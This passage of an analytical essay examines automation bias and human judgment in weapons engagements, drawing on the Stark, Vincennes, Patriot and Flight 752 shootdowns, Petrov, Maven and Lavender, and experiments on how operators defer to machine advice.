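| 21:03 | Is 43 miles away | An operator asks to send a radio warning, and the officer in charge answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Do not notice the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first missile | A lookout takes the light for something on the surface, and the officer notices the turn |
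| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | Send two radio warnings and arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit | Lock a fire-control radar on to the aircraft just before the first hit |

The crew had enough sensor data to act. Operators followed the aircraft for eleven minutes, and four minutes passed between its turn and the first hit. But the sailor who ran the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at about 20:50, and nobody was sitting at the weapons control console. When an ensign finally went to use it, the ship's second-in-command was in the chair and had to move. The captain was in his cabin. The lookout's shout of "missile inbound" reached the control room but not the officer in charge there.

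One operator had also switched off the sound of the missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him from his other work. An alarm with a low threshold should catch more missiles, but this one had given so many false warnings that he silenced it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit. He blamed failures of command. The captain and the officer in charge of the control room resigned from the Navy without facing courts-martial.

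Leaving the Phalanx on automatic might have saved the ship, but the evidence is mixed. The gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since March. The missiles also came in near the edge of the arc that the gun could cover, so the ship might have had to turn first. In automatic mode, nobody would have had to notice the missiles, but the crew would still have had to maintain the gun and point the ship the right way.

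The crew also had reason to be calm. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraqi pilots flew past American ships every day, and a crew that has watched many aircraft pass harmlessly will expect the next one to do the same. But staff officers had warned the Stark that an Iraqi pilot might attack without checking what he was shooting at.

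### USS Vincennes

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) had better evidence. The Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system, which recorded what its sensors picked up and which buttons the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered.

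On the morning of July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Within minutes the crew was convinced that the airliner was an F-14.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code of the civilian type throughout the flight | A military code that they associated with Iranian F-14s |
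| Altitude | A steady climb, to about 12,950 feet at launch | A descent, to 7,800 feet in several accounts |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Increasing, up to 445 knots |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre line | Off the line that airliners normally followed |

Fogarty found a likely source for the military code. An operator had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his equipment collected identification signals stayed over the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and the operator attributed its code to the airliner. His mistake was easy to make with this equipment, and Fogarty recommended looking into a setting that would make the area follow the selected aircraft.

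He could not fully explain the reports of a descent. They came mainly from one petty officer, who called out the falling altitude with growing urgency while his own display showed a climb. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person sure of what is happening unconsciously changes the data to fit. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. The captain's large screens could not show altitude.

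About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and Captain Will Rogers's decision to fire, but he knew of a possible threat for less than four of them and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away before turning the firing key.

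The crew had also sent repeated warnings on two emergency frequencies and received no reply. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to listen to the civilian one. Some of the warnings were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", and in the others the crew did not make clear which aircraft they were warning. An airliner was therefore also quite likely to stay silent, so the silence was weak evidence of an attack.

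Fogarty found no culpable conduct and named stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data as possible major causes. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in Aegis. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense report, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false altitude had been decisive. He reasoned that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked from that position, and that nothing had proved this one harmless.

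Aegis had recorded a civilian code and a steady climb, but somebody still had to conclude from these what the aircraft was. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of an aircraft, and that this was left to human judgment. An operator had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" near the start, and another later added the label "F-14". The investigation therefore does not support the common account of the case, in which the computer was right and the crew overruled it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give a version of this account in *What is Human in Judgment?*, where they write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

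Whether an automatic Aegis would have shot down the airliner depends on the rule its crew had activated. It would have fired under a rule to engage any unknown aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored warnings, but not under a rule that blocked shots at anything climbing in an airway with a civilian code. The second rule could also protect an attacker, because, as Crowe noted, one might send a civilian code and fly in an airway as a disguise.

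A second American ship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims, and others recalled people shouting about a commercial aircraft. So people could read the signs correctly, although the crew of the Sides were not in the middle of a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at them. Nobody on the Sides managed to stop the Vincennes from firing in the minute or so that remained.

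### From the first error to the second

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy gave its commanders revised rules of engagement. Crowe said they emphasised that a ship did not have to be shot at before it responded. Fogarty also listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers. The new rules effectively lowered the threshold for firing, which reduced the risk that a ship would be hit as the Stark was but increased the risk that one would attack an airliner. Nobody can say whether Rogers would have held fire under the older rules, which had also told captains not to absorb a first attack.

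The captain of the Stark, who had not fired, lost his career, while Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against anyone on the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, but here the Navy punished the inaction more severely. It had grounds for treating the crews differently, since the Stark's officers had neglected basic preparations and the crew of the Vincennes was already fighting. Even so, a captain who compared the outcomes could reasonably conclude that shooting was safer for his career.

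The two cases also support giving a machine different powers. A machine that could start an engagement might have helped the Stark, but the Vincennes needed one that could hold fire or make someone recheck the aircraft's altitude. An argument for automatic guns based on the Stark is therefore little help in deciding how to protect airliners.

### Patriot in 2003

Fifteen years after the Vincennes incident, an American Patriot missile crew mistakenly shot down a British Tornado jet after trusting their system's wrong classification of it. The jet was returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. It appeared to be coming straight at them. The crew sent a radio challenge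 that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply, and fired. Both airmen died instantly.

The British board found that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the jet, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004). The statement also lists several contributory factors, including the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and Patriot's wide criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile. The airmen did not know that their equipment had failed. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a warning light should have come on, but a power failure had disabled it too. The same report gives the aircraft's distance from the battery as about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time.

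The battery was also cut off from people who might have had better information. FlightGlobal reports that vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so its crew was operating it in "autonomous mode", meaning without a link to other units. The operators were newly trained. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry concluded they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

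A human was in the loop, but the crew's evidence came almost entirely from the system whose classification they were supposed to check. They could find out little beyond whether the object had answered the challenge, and it had not. If the classification had been correct and they had waited, the missile might have killed them. Few operators would have held fire in that minute, and a Patriot operating automatically would also have fired.

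The missing reply was weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that a 2003 Army briefing said earlier exercises had shown that too few aircraft were positively identified. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 friendly aircraft and 5 hostile objects pass a battery, and that one in ten of the friendly aircraft and all of the hostile objects fail to answer. Of the 105 objects that did not answer, 100, or about 95%, would be friendly. An object's track and speed can help tell friend from enemy, but wide classification criteria reduce that benefit.

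On April 2, another Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American fighter pilot, after the order to ready the launchers triggered an automatic shot. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. He too had acted on a machine's warning when he destroyed the radar.

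The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents. According to MIT Technology Review, it found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board considered an automatic design necessary against heavy missile attacks. It also found that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar aircraft that were tracking friendly planes and could have told the batteries to hold fire. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's remark that the weakness in identification was "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it.

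The Army briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually and stay in contact with other units. The second recommendation is much more relevant to the Tornado shootdown, because a person had already approved that shot and a more manual procedure would have shown the crew the same symbol. A call from a radar aircraft would have given them evidence from outside their own battery.

Operators need to know which parts of a display are reliable. Aegis measured altitude well, so training operators to trust their displays more would have helped on the Vincennes. The same training would have done nothing for the Tornado, because Patriot was prone to mistaking friendly jets flying towards it for missiles. Training operators to trust their displays less might have helped the Tornado but not the Vincennes.

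### Ukraine International Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it had left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq with missiles a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority concluded in its final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had moved the missile unit and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. As a result, the airliner appeared to be approaching from a different direction when it was climbing away from the airport.

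The operator tried to report the target to his command, but the message did not get through. Under his procedures he was not allowed to fire without an order. He fired a missile anyway, and a second about half a minute later. A few days afterwards, a general in the Revolutionary Guards said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

Iran was investigating its own forces, which is a reason to treat its findings with caution. In June 2021, a Canadian forensic team called Iran's official account misleading and superficial, although the team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. It also blamed the Iranian authorities for leaving the airspace open to civilian flights.

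If the Iranian account is right, the unit had instructions to hold fire when the link to command failed, which is the safer default in a place full of airliners. But a frightened operator could ignore those instructions. A firing lock that opened only with a code from headquarters would have saved the airliner. It would also have left the unit unable to fire if an attacker had jammed the link before sending real cruise missiles. A state has strong reason to accept that risk while it allows civilian flights, and much less once it has closed its airspace.

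### Stanislav Petrov

The best-known decision to hold back happened in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow on September 26, 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

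Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He could not launch anything himself, so he did not literally refuse to fire. His superiors would have had only minutes to decide what to do. How close the world came to war that night is therefore uncertain. The story rests largely on interviews that Petrov gave after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and there was no public inquiry into the incident comparable to those into the Stark and the Vincennes.

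In those interviews he said that he expected a real attack to begin with far more than five missiles, that he distrusted a new system the military had rushed into service, and that ground radars showed nothing. He also admitted that he had not been sure. Only the radars were direct evidence about missiles, and his other reasons came from general knowledge that the computer did not have. Sunlight at an unlucky angle was the kind of unforeseen case that rule-based automation often handles badly, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

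Petrov is a strong example of how human judgment can stop a machine's mistake, but the petty officer on the Vincennes had reasoned similarly. Both men had a firm idea of what an attack would look like and gave it more weight than the data in front of them. Petrov's idea happened to be correct. If the United States had opened a war with five missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real warning. His success would be a poor reason to assume that the next officer's expectations will be equally good.

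### Minab and Maven

Newer systems help to choose targets long before anyone fires. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for targeting, combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to find possible targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in one American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, so information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. This helped the United States to attack thousands of targets in a short time.

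During that war, a deadly strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and the attack soon became part of the argument about Maven. At a hearing on September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Maven's wide use in the war does not establish that it selected the school. A school can end up on a target list in several ways:

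- Software labels the building as military because of what a camera recorded.
- An analyst relies on an old database entry for a site that has since changed its use.
- Somebody enters the wrong coordinates, and the weapon hits them accurately.
- The weapon misses a different target nearby.

The machine's recognition failed only in the first case. In the second, Maven might still have contributed by moving an outdated entry through the process faster than anybody could check it. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to publish where the target came from, how old the information was, what the person who approved it saw, and how much time that person had. Without those facts, Minab is a serious reason to examine fast targeting, but it is weak evidence about whether people or software made the mistake.

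### The dispute over Lavender

A dispute about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches large databases for suspected fighters in Gaza, centres on how long people spend approving strikes. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using the system in this way and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

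Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They make the point in a footnote, cite a single newspaper investigation for it and don't discuss the wider controversy. The anonymous officers' accounts therefore conflict with an official denial and a brief scholarly judgment. Nobody outside the Israeli military has published the records that could settle the matter, such as a log of when each file was opened and approved.

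The number of seconds an officer spends checking a target matters less than the dispute suggests. If he checks only whether the target is a man, he can catch cases where the software has marked a woman as a fighter, but he will approve every man it has wrongly marked. Ten minutes for the same check would not change that. He would need both time and different evidence, such as a recent intercepted call or a source who knew the man.

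The explanation from confidence levels would also leave people responsible, but for an earlier decision. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level lowers the threshold for every later target. If the commander accepts that one name in ten will be wrong, about 100 of every 1,000 approved names will be wrong, even if every officer follows the procedure perfectly.

### Why the cases give no error rate

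Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi fighter approached the destroyer USS Coontz. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew asked the aircraft to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, loaded a missile and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship, and the crew correctly held fire. Because investigators write reports about disasters, the episode would probably be forgotten if the Stark's crew had not misjudged a similar approach that week.

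Correct decisions like this one must be very common. Fogarty's report mentions that at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic centre in the region in the week ending July 13, 1988. American ships did not fire on them. That number cannot be the denominator of an error rate either, because hardly any of those airliners flew low towards a warship during a gunfight, and nobody counted the ones that did.

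The Patriot cases come closest to giving a rate of wrong shots. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the 2003 war, which is consistent with eleven engagements, two of friendly aircraft and nine of Iraqi missiles. With so few engagements, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. This share is also very different from the chance that a friendly aircraft would be shot at, because coalition aircraft flew past the batteries throughout the war and nearly all of them returned.

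Counting accidents can make the safer method look more dangerous. Suppose crews who decide alone meet 100 doubtful aircraft and wrongly shoot down two, while crews with an automatic system meet 1,000 and wrongly shoot down five. Investigators would write more reports about the automatic system, although its error rate is a quarter as high. If the numbers of encounters were reversed, the automatic system's error rate would be 25 times as high, but the number of reports would be the same.

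Missed engagements are even harder to count because many leave no trace. When a crew wrongly ignores a hostile aircraft, an inquiry follows only if the aircraft attacks, whereas shooting down an airliner always leads to one. If the hostile pilot changes his mind, the crew goes on believing it judged him correctly. When a machine or a person vetoes a shot, nobody learns for certain what the target would have done.

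Memory distorts the record further. Several sailors on the Vincennes recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one said he could not get the number out of his mind. According to the recordings, the airliner passed through that height about half a minute after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Without the recordings, investigators would have had several witnesses who agreed on a mistaken account. Sharp's team had to piece together the timeline for the Stark from testimony, logs and radio recordings made on another ship, and shifted some times by a minute to make them fit.

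A military that wanted to know its actual rates of wrong shots and failures to fire would have to record ordinary encounters as well, including every shot that someone considered but did not take. Even then, it would often not know whether an unidentified aircraft that flew away had been hostile. In an experiment, researchers know whether each target is hostile because they decide it in advance.

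## Experiments and surveys on human operators

An experimenter can show hundreds of people the same target and change only the advice they receive. Most such experiments look for two errors. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Either error can cause a wrong engagement or a missed one, depending on the advice.

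### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, and picked only civilians who had attended university and were no older than 25. The test went like this:

1. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.
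2. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.
3. They then judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
4. After most answers, an adviser offered its own identification. The text presented it as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.
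5. Participants kept their answer or changed it.

The researchers randomized whether the AI's advice was right. Their main results come from the five easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against the features they could still see. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. Adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

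The second pair is about twice as high mainly because it counts only trials in which the AI was wrong, while the first also includes trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. Even the second pair includes participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to give up. We can estimate how many from the practice rounds, in which cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%.

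| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which the AI was wrong and the participant had been right (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The cadets did better than the civilians on every measure. Part of the gap may reflect how well each group had learned the task, because a civilian who gets 52% right is doing little better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, although five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill.

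The algorithm aversion figures have a more serious problem. By the published count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias had not reduced their algorithm aversion.

These counts almost certainly include cadets who had agreed with the AI from the start. The 236 cadets judged 1,180 easier pictures between them, and the AI advised on four in nine, or about 524. The published total is 516, so it must cover nearly every trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. If the AI was right in half of these trials, the counts would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 229 times out of about 258, or nearly 90% of the time. It is much more likely that in most of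 those 258 trials the cadet had already given the right answer. At 77% accuracy, that would have happened in about 200 of them.

On these assumptions, the cadets rejected correct advice in about 30 of 60 disagreements, and the civilians in about 300 of 380. A small change in the share of correct advice would alter these estimates a lot, so the published figures can't show whether the cadets were less averse than the civilians or equally averse. Nor can they show that aversion was the more common error. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

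Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. The civilians hardly distinguished between the advisers. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit for an officer, but it could not help in this experiment because the "well-tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the one still in testing.

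Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably explains the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, who earned a tiny amount of course credit. They took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had made AI far more familiar. They were also mostly American men, while most of the civilians were women and many lived outside the United States. Nobody was in danger during the test, and the median cadet finished it in 12 minutes.

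The design also leaves out one form of automation bias, which is doing nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. Participants always gave their own answer before they received any advice, whereas a radar operator whose software fails to detect a missile may never consider the question.

### Nine countries

The civilians in that comparison came from a larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the test to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They studied how people's background in AI affects their use of its advice, and measured that background with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience.

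People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

But changing an answer is not in itself an error, since about half the advice was right. The curve shows who was easiest to persuade, not necessarily who was most biased. A more relevant result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI were better at telling when to accept its correction, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The top of the scale is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

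Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had failed every practice picture did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance.

Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they learned about AI. The curve therefore can't establish that a short introduction to AI would move an army's operators from distrust to overconfidence, and so be worse than none.

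### Deciding to kill after a robot disagrees

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

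| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have done much better by ignoring the robot. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made little difference, and a machine that only displayed text was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

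It is less clear that Holbrook's participants were being unreasonable. Once the symbol had vanished, nothing in the picture could show them the right answer, and they were only about 55% confident in their first answers. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which was mistaken but understandable, since the robot had said it was programmed to process imagery. It had also said it could make mistakes, and it disagreed with them half the time, which might have made them suspicious. Automation bias, strictly defined, requires that a person had some way of knowing the advice was wrong. The West Point cadets could look at the wing and the tail, while Holbrook's participants could rely only on a fading memory of the symbol.

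When the robot disagreed, participants gave up an "enemy" identification more readily than a "civilian" one, so they were more easily talked out of a strike than into one. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. If real operators behave the same way, they would follow wrong advice to hold fire more often than wrong advice to fire. That would protect civilians, but it would also make operators more likely to hold fire against real attackers.

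Advice can also change how many deaths people will accept. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control exercise. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war. One option would save every civilian but let six million soldiers die, another would save every soldier but let four million civilians die, and the other three were compromises. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When it then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human had almost the same effect.

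Sixteen of the 30 finished with the answer they had first given. No group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers kept asking. The result still matters for anyone who expects the operator to supply the values and the machine the facts, because an assistant that frames a strike in terms of total deaths may affect how its operator weighs a wrong engagement against a missed one.

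### Machines that recognise friends

Those experiments used cadets, students and members of the public, but an older one used soldiers with loaded rifles. In the autumn of 2002, Kogler tested 12 US military police soldiers on a firing range for *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003). In each scenario, ten enemy and five friendly targets popped up, distinguishable only by their camouflage pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, with the 2% goggles approaching conditions at dusk.

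In some scenarios, a soldier could press a switch on the rifle to check whether a target was friendly. A headset then played "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown". One version of the aid identified all five friendly targets, and another identified only three. Kogler told the soldiers beforehand which version they had.

Without the aid, soldiers in the darkest goggles shot an average of 3.4 of the five friendly targets. With the perfect aid they shot none, in 180 chances. In the clearest goggles, soldiers with the faulty aid did not shoot significantly more friends than soldiers with the perfect aid. In the darker goggles they did, because they relied more on the aid, which labelled two of the five friends "unknown". But in the darkest goggles they still shot significantly fewer friends with the faulty aid than with no aid. Kogler warns that an unreliable aid may increase friendly fire if soldiers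 misuse it, which may be true in other conditions but did not happen in his test.

Part of the difficulty is that "unknown" can mean a friend or an enemy. With the faulty aid, ten enemies and two friends in each scenario produced that answer, so a soldier who fired at every "unknown" would hit a friend one time in six. The lack of response from the British jet that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003 was ambiguous in the same way.

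The soldiers missed about one enemy target in ten, with or without the aid, and using it did not slow them down. The experiment's design made these results likely, because the aid never identified an enemy as a friend and so never gave soldiers a false reason to hold fire. A real system could misidentify an enemy who had captured a friendly transmitter.

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a study for Canada's defence research agency, tested two aids in a simulated firefight. One was a rifle-mounted device, much like Kogler's, that sent a query signal to a target. The other was a hand-held display that showed the positions of friendly soldiers. Twenty-four people tried both, and with either aid they hit more enemies and fewer friends than with no aid.

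In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the display by ten seconds, and participants shot significantly more friends. Warning them about the delay did not help. A soldier who walks at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, so a figure in a doorway may be a friend whom the display still shows across the street. Participants knew this but still leaned strongly towards firing. Perhaps they could not correct for the delay quickly enough, or perhaps they took an empty spot on the display as permission to fire.

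A person advised by a machine can also be less accurate than the machine alone. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. With advice from a system that was more than 90.5% accurate, they did better than they had alone, but never as well as the system alone, because they overturned some of its correct answers and accepted some of its errors. A person with a veto over a weapon might still be worth having even if they lowered its overall accuracy, since that measure counts wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire equally.

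Fatigue makes an operator's judgment harder to trust. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people on an undersea threat-detection task. Automatic cues did not improve performance when participants were alert, and detection with the cues did not get worse when they were tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A watchkeeper's answer to "Are you sure?" may therefore be less useful at four in the morning than at noon.

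Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Kogler had tested soldiers' reliance on a fallible aid more than twenty years earlier, but with only 12 people. Experienced crews who work with automated weapons every day may behave differently from both groups, because they have had time to learn where their system fails and to get used to agreeing with it. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and late-career officers.

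### The 2006 survey and Arkin's argument

Researchers can't ethically exhaust and enrage soldiers and then expose civilians to them, but they can at least ask soldiers what they did. Between August 28 and October 3, 2006, a US Army Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007) reports that about 10% said they had mistreated civilians, through physical violence or damage to property. Those with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

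Fewer than half of the Marines and only slightly more than half of the soldiers would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian, according to HuffPost. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to the Sun Journal.

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, used these findings to argue that robots could behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. He reasoned that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, feels no anger or fear, and would not distort new information to fit its expectations, as the crew of the Vincennes apparently did. He added that a robot working beside soldiers could record what they did and report abuses that their comrades would not.

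The survey is good evidence that some soldiers behave badly and that others cover for them, but much weaker evidence about whether soldiers or autonomous weapons would choose targets better. Hitting a prisoner or smashing a family's furniture is a crime or close to one, but it is not a decision to fire, and the 10% figure does not measure how many soldiers shot someone they should have spared. The figure probably overstates mistreatment across the whole force because officials chose the units with the most combat exposure, although soldiers may not have admitted everything they did.

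Removing anger would not prevent most of the mistreatment either. Suppose, as an invented example, that a third of the soldiers were very angry and twice as likely as the rest to mistreat civilians. If 10% of all the soldiers mistreated civilians, the rate would be 15% among the angry soldiers and 7.5% among the others. If anger caused that difference, removing it would lower the overall rate only to 7.5%. The remaining mistreatment would come from other things, such as contempt for the local population or a sergeant who ignored it. The people who write a robot's target profile and send it into a village might still feel that contempt, even though the robot does not.

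Arkin's point about reporting is stronger, but a camera on a soldier's rifle could make the same record as a weapon that fires by itself. An army that wanted fewer abuses could start with such cameras or with shorter deployments, since the Pentagon's report also linked misconduct to stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

### Marshall's riflemen

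The best-known claim that soldiers fail to fire comes from the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that only about 15% of the men in an average Second World War infantry company used their weapons during a day of hard fighting, and that the figure rarely rose above 25% even in the most aggressive companies. He thought that an ordinary man resisted killing so deeply that he would avoid it if he could. Marshall said his evidence came from group interviews with several hundred companies soon after they had fought.

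Historians have found little to support Marshall's numbers. In the 1980s, Roger Spiller found no sign in the surviving notebooks that Marshall had collected statistics on who fired. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews did not remember him asking who had fired. Marshall also gave different totals for the companies he had interviewed. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same war, and found few complaints about men who would not shoot.

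Marshall later estimated that just over half of soldiers fired their weapons in the Korean War, and his admirers attributed the increase to more realistic training. The increase is no more reliable than his first figure, because that figure is not a sound baseline.

Even an accurate count of the men who fired would not have shown how often soldiers fail to shoot when they should. A rifleman may not fire because he sees no enemy, because he is carrying ammunition for a machine gun, or because a shot would give away his position. Marshall would also have needed to know how many men had a target in view and a reason to shoot at it. Some soldiers surely did hold back out of fear or conscience, as Orwell did when he chose not to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier, but nobody can turn Marshall's percentage into an error rate.

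### Wrong shots, missed shots and deference

In several of these experiments, people relied on a machine most when they had little else to go on. Kogler's soldiers did so when they wore the darkest goggles, Holbrook's participants when they were unsure of their memory, and the civilians in nine countries when they had failed at practice. This is sensible if the machine performs better than they do, but dangerous when smoke or darkness also impairs the machine, because operators then rely on it most just as it becomes less accurate. An army should therefore test an identification aid in the conditions where crews will have to rely on it, and give little weight to its score on a clear day.

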